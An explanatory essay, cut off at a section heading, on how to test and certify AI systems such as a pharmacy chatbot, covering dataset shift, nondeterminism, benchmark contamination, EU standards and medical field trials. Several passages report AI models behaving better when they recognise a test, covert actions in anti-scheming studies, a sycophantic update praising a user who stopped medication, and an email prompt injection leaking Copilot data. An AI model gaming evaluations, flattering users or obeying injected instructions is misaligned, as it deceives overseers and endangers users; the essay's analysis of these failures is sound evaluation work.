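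The mix of test questions must also match the mix in use. Suppose 80% of the chain's questions are routine, and the chatbot gets 1 in 2,000 of them dangerously wrong. The other 20% come from worried people at night, and it gets 1 in 200 of those dangerously wrong. The overall rate is 1.4 in 1,000, which is over the limit. If only 5% of the test questions are of the second kind, the expected rate in the test falls to about 0.7 in 1,000, which is under the limit. Running more tests in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Such a difference between the cases tested and those met in use is called dataset shift.

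Even a test with cases in the right proportions can hide danger to a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated a system with a failure limit of 5%. The system failed 2% of the time for most users, but 15% of the time for a group that made up 1% of them. An audit of 400 cases approved the system with 85% probability, and one of 1,600 cases did so almost every time. The larger audit was working correctly, since the overall failure rate was below 5%.

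If 1% of the pharmacy's questions concern toddlers, a proportional sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are answered correctly, the failure rate for toddlers could still be nearly 1 in 10. deVadoss calculates that, in the simulated case, a guarantee for the small group requires 312 cases from that group, which means auditing 31,200 cases in total if the auditor samples everyone in proportion. A tester who deliberately writes questions about toddlers needs only 3,000 of them to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and an auditor of live traffic could check every toddler question for a month. These methods make the guarantee practical as long as someone identifies the group beforehand.

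A chatbot might also behave better during a test. Researchers have found that some language models act differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them, and the tidy English questions that the pharmacy's testers type in office hours are easy to tell from customers' questions. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system had a true failure rate of 6%, above the 5% limit, but failed 60% less often whenever it recognised a test. An audit of 400 cases wrongly approved it 0.2% of the time if it recognised none of the tests, 9% if it recognised half and 74% if it recognised all of them. The 60% is an assumption, and nobody knows the right value for a real chatbot. An auditor can't correct for this effect by raising the confidence level, because the calculation would still treat the audit results as typical of normal use.

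### The same question can get different answers

A laboratory that reruns a dishwasher gets nearly the same temperature, but a chatbot's answer can change when a customer rewords the question, or even when the wording is identical.

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the layout of test questions, such as the spacing, capital letters and separators, but kept the content the same. The accuracy of one Llama 2 model moved by as much as 76 percentage points. That model is long out of date, and each prompt included a few worked examples, which most people don't give a chatbot. Format still matters for newer models, though, as the missing marker in Kimi K2's chat template showed.

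For the pharmacy, this means "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is one wording among thousands. Customers misspell warfarin, call it "my blood thinner", or mention it only in their third message. A test with one neat phrasing per topic shows only how well the chatbot handles neat phrasings. It is better to sample wordings from real conversations and to include this variation in the population that the standard specifies.

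Identical runs can produce different results for two main reasons. The more familiar one is deliberate randomness in how the software chooses text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can reduce this randomness, or turn it off so that the software always picks the most probable token.

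Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To save money, a host processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch's size can alter the order of the additions. Usually this has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

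Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A host can make this change, but the pharmacy can't because it rents its model. Its chatbot may therefore answer differently at a busy hour because other companies' customers are using the same computers.

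Both birthplaces are correct, and most variation of this kind is harmless. It matters to a performance standard because the chatbot can pass a question on one attempt and fail it on another. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer to a question about children's paracetamol 2% of the time. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a good answer and record a pass. To have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one, the tester would need to ask about 150 times.

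To estimate the overall failure rate, the chain should ask as many different questions as its budget allows, each only once, because repeats of the same question are not independent samples of what customers ask. It should ask a question many times only if it is on a short list of those where a mistake could kill someone. Benchmarks that compare models often need repetition too, because chance could otherwise change the ranking.

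### Test questions wear out

Test questions for a language model lose value much faster than a thermometer, which still measures the temperature of a dishwasher door correctly after ten years. This is partly because the model may have been trained on the questions. Once researchers publish a benchmark, people copy its questions and answers onto websites, and developers collect text from those sites to train the next model. That model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

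In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked whether models had memorised benchmark answers by commissioning more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain all high scores, but new problems were needed to tell which ones it does explain.

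The pharmacy chain can keep its test questions off the internet, but if it rents the model, its staff send every question to the AI company's computers each time they run the test. The contract determines whether the company may store the questions or train on them, so the chain should settle those terms before the first test.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that every serious system scores close to full marks. If the chain has 500 questions and each new version of the chatbot gets all of them right, the test no longer separates a good version from a slightly better one. A perfect score on 500 questions also doesn't prove very much, since the chatbot could still give about 60 dangerous answers a day. Errors in the answer key start to matter near the top of the scale too. If three of the 500 official answers are wrong, a chatbot with a perfect score has given three wrong answers.

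Test answers also go out of date as medical advice changes. When a regulator revises its advice on a drug, a chatbot that gives the new advice will lose marks if the test still uses the old answer. The chain therefore has to replace questions regularly, but the new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so scores from different years may not be comparable. The chain can run both sets on the same version of the chatbot to see how much of a change in score comes from the questions.

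### A failure rate with an expiry date

If tests cover one configuration and a particular mix of uses, and the measure itself becomes outdated, it would make sense to state these limits on the certificate, which is the core of deVadoss's proposal. A claim that a system conforms would state the exact configuration, the mix of uses, the maximum failure rate, the confidence level, a date or number of uses after which the claim lapses, and a fallback to use when it does.

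The pharmacy might claim, at 95% confidence, that this configuration gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions when adult, child and pregnancy questions come in the listed proportions. The claim would hold for the next 900,000 questions, or about 90 days. If it expires, monitoring raises an alarm or anyone changes the configuration, customers would speak to a pharmacist by telephone until the chatbot passes again.

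The AI Act requires much less than this. A high-risk system is assessed before it goes on the market and again after a substantial modification, but as deVadoss points out, its certificate has no confidence level or expiry date of this sort. Approvals in some other fields can already lapse. In the United States, an aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate remains effective only while its owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

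A company that chooses its own mix of uses has a reason to leave out the difficult ones, as in the example of the night-time questions. deVadoss suggests comparing the declared mix with real traffic afterwards and charging the company a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. In 500 simulated markets without a penalty, companies declared the honest mix in only about 2% of cases, and systems that were actually over the limit won approval 46% of the time. When the weight on the penalty was ten times the value of the certificate, wrongful approvals fell to 0.2%. The penalty limits how much failure a dishonest declaration can hide, though it doesn't make every company honest. It also requires an outsider to see the traffic, which for the pharmacy includes customers' questions about their health.

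His answer to systems that recognise tests is to audit real use. Before any questions arrive, the auditor picks at random which ones to check and publishes the list in an encrypted form that nobody can read or alter. After experts have judged those answers, the auditor reveals the list to prove that nobody picked the cases to suit the result. Since the chatbot can't tell which questions are on the list, it can't behave better for those. The statistics are sound, but the method needs a chatbot that is already talking to customers, so it can't give a regulator evidence before release. A trial period in which a pharmacist approves each answer before it goes out might solve this, but it would be expensive.

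The "error budget" addresses the risk that a bad system may pass by chance when testing is repeated. Every test carries some risk of this, and a company that retests after each change runs it many times. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of withdrawal and retesting, with the bad systems exactly at the limit, and compared three ways of setting the permitted chance of error.

| Rule for retesting | Runs in which at least one bad system passed | Good systems that passed |
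|---|---|---|
| Same chance of error each time | 23% | 94% |
| Halve the chance of error each time | 1% | 21% |
| Spend from a budget that each pass tops up | 34% | 92% |

Halving is the safest rule for the public, but it is impractical for anyone who changes a system often. If the pharmacy revised its prompt every fortnight and started from a 5% chance of error, its 26th revision would need about 21,000 clean tests, compared with 3,000 for a single assessment. The top-up rule looks worst in the first column, but it controls a different measure, the share of certificates that go to bad systems, which stayed below 3%. A regulator could reasonably prefer the top-up rule for advice on hair dye, but for advice on children's doses, even one bad system in circulation may be too many.

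The proposal also counts the harm caused by switching a system off. In one simulation, the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. Withdrawing the system when an alarm went off cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. The human substitute failed on only 1% of tasks, but if handing over each task caused other harm equivalent to more than 0.19 failures, withdrawal did more harm than good overall, even though it greatly reduced the incident count. For example, if the pharmacy's chatbot goes offline and customers wait an hour on the telephone or guess the dose, nobody records the waits or guesses as chatbot incidents.

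These results all come from simulations that deVadoss designed after drafting the theory, so they illustrate the proposal but don't test it independently. The simulations leave out differences in the severity of errors and mistakes by the people marking the answers. Most use a limit of 5%, which would allow the pharmacy 500 dangerous answers a day. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, each audit would have to be about fifty times larger to work as well.

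The rule that any change ends the claim is also hard to apply to a rented model. deVadoss would identify each configuration by a digest, a short code that a computer calculates from the files and that changes if they change. The pharmacy can calculate a digest for its prompt and leaflets, but for the rented model it would again have to rely on the AI company's word. The statistics also don't determine how long a claim should last.

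This form of claim is worth adopting even if the penalties and sealed audits prove impractical. Printing the population, failure rate, confidence level and expiry date next to a safety claim takes little effort, and it would let a reader see that "passed all our tests" meant 300 tests on last spring's version. Someone must still choose the acceptable failure rate before the calculation begins, because the form doesn't provide it.

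### Europe's unfinished standards

In the EU, harmonised standards are the obvious place to look for such numbers. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, systems that meet it are presumed to comply with the law, as with a dishwasher's designated standard. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

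The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had expected in a brief that high-risk systems would start complying in August 2026 and that standards would define how to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover apply from August 2028.

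One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is ready. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had listed the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers the procedures a provider follows to manage quality, such as who signs off a test and where the records go. A company could follow the standard and still sell a chatbot that gives bad advice if it set itself a low pass mark.

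The standards that deal more directly with measurement are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists risk management, bias, data quality, cybersecurity and the conformity assessment framework among the European standards under development. An international standard for evaluating the accuracy of language systems was also unfinished. For general-purpose models, European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. Companies can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so doesn't bring the presumption of conformity.

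To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft standard can skip the usual formal vote if its public enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. The two organisations called this measure exceptional and temporary. It will get standards out sooner, but they may be published with flaws that experts found during the enquiry.

The process has also been criticized for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, examined documents from the Commission and the standards bodies during an inquiry into how the Commission adopts AI standards, described in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman asks the Commission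 for more openness about how those bodies work. People have good reason to ask who sits on the committees if these will influence how much failure the public must tolerate.

The draft on accuracy may not contain any such limit. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers recruitment software, border control and medical advice can tell a provider how to choose and report a metric, but it can hardly set one error rate for all of them. The limit for children's paracetamol will therefore have to come from a medicines regulator or the pharmacy itself.

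## Testing for the settings in which the system will be used

That limit, whoever sets it, will apply to the questions customers actually ask, but the evidence will come from questions chosen for a test. As the night-time questions showed, a chatbot can therefore pass when it should fail.

### The same chatbot with a different mix of questions

Let *x* be a case, such as a customer's message, and *y* the right response to it. Test cases come from a probability distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each case and right response occur together. Real cases come from a distribution *Q*(*x*, *y*). Dataset shift means that *P* and *Q* differ. If the system responds to *x* with *f*(*x*), a test estimates how often *f*(*x*) is right under *P*, but customers get its accuracy under *Q*. The two accuracies can differ even though *f* is the same.

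The numbers below are invented for the pharmacy chatbot.

| Kind of question | Answered correctly | Share of the test | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and in English | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| Vague, or missing a key fact | 90% | 8% | 25% |
| Partly in another language | 80% | 2% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | | 97.9% | 93.9% |

The chatbot is no worse at any kind of question than it was in the test, but it now gives about 610 wrong answers a day instead of the 210 expected from the test. If the chain had known the real proportions, it could have calculated the 93.9% in advance by weighting each row's accuracy by its real share. This method only works for kinds of question that the test included. If nobody had tested a message in Polish, for example, the chain would have no accuracy figure to weight.

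Reweighting also fails when the right response to a question changes, for instance because a regulator has lowered a maximum dose. And a change in how common a condition is can make an alarm less useful, even if it detects the condition as well as before. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of the patients who have an illness and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. On a ward where 10% of patients have the illness, 40% of its alerts are correct. Where only 2% have it, 11% are correct, and the nurses may well stop checking them.

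### A sepsis alarm in other people's hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Hundreds of hospitals started using it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

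In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Results differed at other hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside evaluations of this version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

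Dataset shift explained only part of the gap. The model used antibiotic orders as a clue, though a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. Comparisons with non-clinical records of who had sepsis may also have distorted the results. In 2022, Epic replaced the model with a version that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems while the old one ran silently.

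| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 and 0.84 | 0.82 and 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, lowest and highest site (threshold set to catch 60% of cases) | 7% and 14% | 13% and 26% |

The maker's new version was better at every site, but the sites still differed a good deal, even after each had fine-tuned its own copy. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients. Wong and colleagues think the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse in specialist hospitals, where sepsis tends to develop later in complicated cases.

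The new figures call for some caution. At Michigan the study left out the 30% of sepsis cases that began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable that early. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study then counted as signs of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is, though sepsis rates did not rise after the switch. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

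Fine-tuning a model for one hospital can make it less accurate at another. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one of three American hospitals, then tested them at the other two. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored an AUC of 0.848 on NIH images and 0.645 on images from Boston. Further training on 5,000 Boston images raised the Boston score to 0.883 but lowered the NIH score from 0.835 to 0.691 in the before-and-after comparison. The study covers only one type of model and one condition, but it casts doubt on using a single certificate for every hospital, since the version that suits Boston may be the wrong one for the hospital where the model was first trained.

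### What changes when members of the public use the model

Sepsis scores go to trained staff, but a pharmacy chatbot is used by customers, who have to decide what to tell it and what to do with its reply. A test that leaves out the customers can miss most of the problems.

The clearest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and terrible headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Then 1,298 people in Britain each took one or two scenarios and said what they would do and which conditions they suspected. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three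 language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a language model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

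The transcripts help to show where accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, so about 26 percentage points were lost before the user had a correct suggestion to act on. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave incomplete information, and more symptoms came up later in fewer than half of those 16. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking out the correct ones.

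The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. Even when the models had all the facts, they were right about the course of action only 56% of the time, so it would be unfair to blame users for the whole shortfall.

Tests without human users did not predict any of this. In several cases, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human ones, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right action either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. A company that tests its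 chatbot on simulated customers should therefore first check that they fail in the same places as human customers.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that the participants were healthy people acting out a script for £2.25. A real patient feels the pain and doesn't have to remember it from a page, but may also be too frightened to describe it well.

### Do newer models do better?

The experiment used models from 2024 that are long obsolete. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound, and say it is unclear whether models that score higher on medical tests will also do better with real users.

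In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. It rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test resembled an exam, with a forced choice of four letters and no clarifying questions, and that people don't use health chatbots that way. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, both in that format and as patient-style messages. The objection is a good one, because the format of a test is itself a difference between *P* and *Q*. But researchers wrote the patient-style messages too, so these can't show what a worried person would have left out.

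Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by having 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Those four were about 28% more accurate on average. This fits the Oxford transcripts, where people left out things that nobody asked about, and it suggests that a good part of the loss comes from a design fault that companies can fix. The pharmacy could act on this straight away by having its chatbot ask about age, other medicines and pregnancy before it mentions a dose.

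However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five likely diagnoses and did not measure what people did after reading it, the step where the performance of Bean's participants fell the most. It is therefore still unclear whether current models have closed the gap. A larger trial that finished in July 2025, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, might help answer this. It enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI chatbot with an ordinary internet search.

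### Why nobody can list the uses

Every study discussed so far began with a known use, such as spotting sepsis or deciding whether to call an ambulance. With a general-purpose assistant, testers first have to find out what people use it for. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with one such assistant, Microsoft Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned someone's own symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms and emotional health were more common in the evening and at night. The paper also cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

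A provider can write "not for medical advice" in its terms, which may change the product's intended purpose in law but probably won't stop many people from asking for it. The provider can also use its logs to test the system on what people asked last month. This is worth doing, but these tests will always lag behind what people do with the system. For example, when a new version can read photographs, customers will send pictures of their rashes, which won't appear in logs from the previous version.

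Tools cause a different problem because they change the harm a mistake can do. While the pharmacy's chatbot only produces text, a wrong answer harms someone only if a customer reads it and acts on it. If the chain adds a tool that sends repeat prescriptions to the dispensary, the same mistake can put the wrong medicine in a customer's bag. Adding the tool doesn't change the model's weights or its score on medical questions, but the chain tested the chatbot for bad advice, not for wrong orders.

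The number of cases to test also grows quickly. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five tool calls for each customer question. Small error rates matter more in long tasks. A model that goes wrong on 1 step in 100 has a 40% chance of at least one error in a 50-step task, if the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them.

When a model has internet access, strangers can write part of its input. In an attack known as prompt injection, a web page or email contains instructions to the model that its user never gave. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described how a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Testing Copilot's answers to benign questions would not have found it, because the danger came from combining a model that follows instructions with access to private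 files and a way to send data out.

### A teddy bear that passes the toy tests

Chatbot toys raise all of these issues in a product that regulators already know how to test. In Britain and the EU, laboratories check toys against the EN 71 standards, and there is a separate standard for electric toys. They pull at the eyes and seams to see whether small parts come off, drop the toy on a hard surface, hold a flame to the fur and measure the chemicals that could leach out when a child sucks it. These are sensible tests with a clear worst case, and the result for one toy holds for the whole production line.

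None of these tests involves talking to the bear. Once it can talk, the hazards include what it tells a child to do, how it responds to a secret, whether it keeps a lonely child talking when the child wants to stop, and where the recordings go. The maker can also change all of this remotely while the fur and eyes stay the same.

In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of several such toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma, a FoloToy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. Safeguards that held up in short exchanges tended to weaken in longer ones. A laboratory that asked the bear 3,000 questions, each in a fresh conversation, might have passed it because the test would not have included long conversations. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access and FoloToy withdrew the bear, but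 it was back on sale within weeks.

In January 2026, security researchers found that Bondu, another maker of talking toys, had left about 50,000 records of children's conversations open to almost anyone with a Google account. The British politicians' demand for proof of safety before sale followed in November.

The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, will require manufacturers to consider children's mental health when they assess digital toys. This duty improves on tests of seams and fur, but someone still has to design a test for it. Using adults to imitate five-year-olds would be convenient, but they would probably not do it very well, as Bean's simulated patients suggest. Testing with children exposes them to the toy before anyone knows it is safe, so the earliest trials would need a parent in the room and a way to block a reply before the toy speaks it.

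### Models that notice the test

In all these cases the tester failed to reproduce the conditions of use. A tester may also fail because the system can distinguish testing from use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognize when they are being tested. They asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from benchmarks and some from real use, were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in early 2025, reached an AUC of 0.83, well above the 0.5 expected by chance but below the human comparison group's 0.92.

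A model that can spot a test when asked to look for one may not think about tests unprompted, or act differently in them. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives evidence on both points. The model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had seen so much awareness of being tested in an early version that it did not think its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without a lot of further work.

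Training against bad behaviour can make test results harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was probably being tested, and such thoughts made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, and nobody can say exactly how much.

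The car industry had a similar scandal. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on the road with measuring equipment on board. The EU has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

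With both the car and the language model, the tester gets a good result that doesn't apply outside the laboratory, but the causes differ. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, investigators could find it in the code, and courts could punish the people responsible. A language model can learn to recognize tests from its training data without anyone intending it, and there is no line of code to delete to stop it. The car also had only two settings, whereas a model can classify a conversation as more or less likely to be a test, and can be wrong. The pharmacy's chatbot might mistake a customer's oddly precise question about overdoses for a test when the customer is in serious trouble.

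The remedy from the Volkswagen case does apply to AI systems. Examiners had to test the cars on the road, and the chain can likewise test the model with real messages and audit the answers it gives in use. Realistic tests make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, but as a model gets better at noticing small details, the tests will have to become more realistic.

### Trying the system out on real people

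Few evaluations of medical chatbots have involved real cases. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, 5% of which used real patient data. Field trials have become more common since, and they differ a lot in what they can prove.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes one trial in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one under the safety rules set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The trial had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received funding from Google's parent company. Watching every chat protects patients, but it is expensive, which keeps such trials small. Even if the 98 conversations were a fair sample, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as 3%, which would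 mean 300 a day at the pharmacy's volume.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a larger trial with a proper comparison, in which 2,069 patients at two health centres saw a specialist with or without first giving their history to a chatbot called PreA. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who used PreA without staff help, and doctors rated the coordination of care much higher. The chatbot worked just as well without staff help as with it. This is strong evidence that PreA is useful in those two centres. However, the main measures were time and satisfaction, and a consultation could also be shorter because the doctor relied on a mistaken summary.

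Staged release tests the system on real customers' questions while limiting how many people it can harm. The chain might open its chatbot to 1% of customers, or 100 questions a day, and widen access only if pharmacists who read every answer find no serious problem. After 30 days they would have read 3,000 answers. If the chatbot were dangerously wrong once in 200 answers, the first month would produce about 15 dangerous answers, compared with 1,500 in a full launch.

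But the 1% has to be chosen at random. If the chain invites volunteers, it will mostly get people who are comfortable with chatbots and write clearly. A June trial won't include the winter flu season, and a sample of 3,000 questions will include few about any one rare medicine. Staged release is also an experiment on customers, so it is acceptable only after laboratory tests have ruled out the failures they can detect. For a model whose weights will be published online, staged release works only until publication, because nobody can take the weights back.

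The organisation that will use the system is often the only one that can sample the right cases. Epic could not have known which threshold suited Michigan, and Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates the difference between a good local test and a poor one with an example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94% accurate. One hospital introduced the model in a random order that allows a comparison with earlier care, and it logs every time a clinician overrules the model. The other let its doctors use the model as they liked and has no evidence except the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can tell whether patients are better off with the model and whether doctors overrule it mainly for one group of patients.

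Hospitals can run a new model silently first, as the four health systems did with Epic's old version, and compare its scores with what happened. The pharmacy could do the same by having its chatbot draft answers that only the pharmacists see. This would test the chatbot on genuine first messages at no risk to customers. It would be a much weaker test of the rest of the conversation, because customers would be replying to a pharmacist, who might ask better questions than the chatbot. Even this limited test will be hard for small deployers. An independent pharmacy that rents the same chatbot may get 50 questions a day, so it would need two months to collect 3,000 answers, and a pharmacist would have to mark each one.

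## Checking the maker's own changes: updates, instructions and learning in use

An independent pharmacy that needs two months to collect 3,000 answers also needs the chatbot to stay the same for that long, but it may not. The AI company can retrain the model, staff can edit the system prompt, engineers can alter the software that runs the weights, and some systems change in response to their users. Each kind of change has gone wrong at companies with far more testers than a pharmacy has, and some of those companies later explained why their tests missed the problem.

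### Retraining: the flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a retrained version of the same name. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with and encouraging users even when they were angry, impulsive or wrong. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, which draws on research by The Future Society, repeats a CNN report that the model told a user it was proud of them after they announced that they had stopped their medication and had a spiritual awakening. A pharmacist would call that answer dangerous, although it contains no false claim about any medicine.

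OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

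The new version did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the test even if its advice was bad.

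The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Engineers edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap, then began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A dishwasher maker could not put a faulty machine in every customer's kitchen within two days, or recall it as fast as OpenAI reversed the update. OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches, even when A/B results looked good, and to announce even subtle updates.

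A more recent release shows how hard that promise is to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers retrained versions of two models, Sol and Luna, that went into ChatGPT on 6 August. The July versions stayed in use in the company's coding and work products, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" then referred to two different models. The August version of Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced in ChatGPT and did better on health questions. But in long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of its messages that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%.

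OpenAI released it anyway, because an experiment with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It said it would investigate why the two results differed. The decision is defensible, since the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and don't represent normal use. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of normal use, so a live experiment can easily include too few of them to reveal a problem.

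### Edited instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

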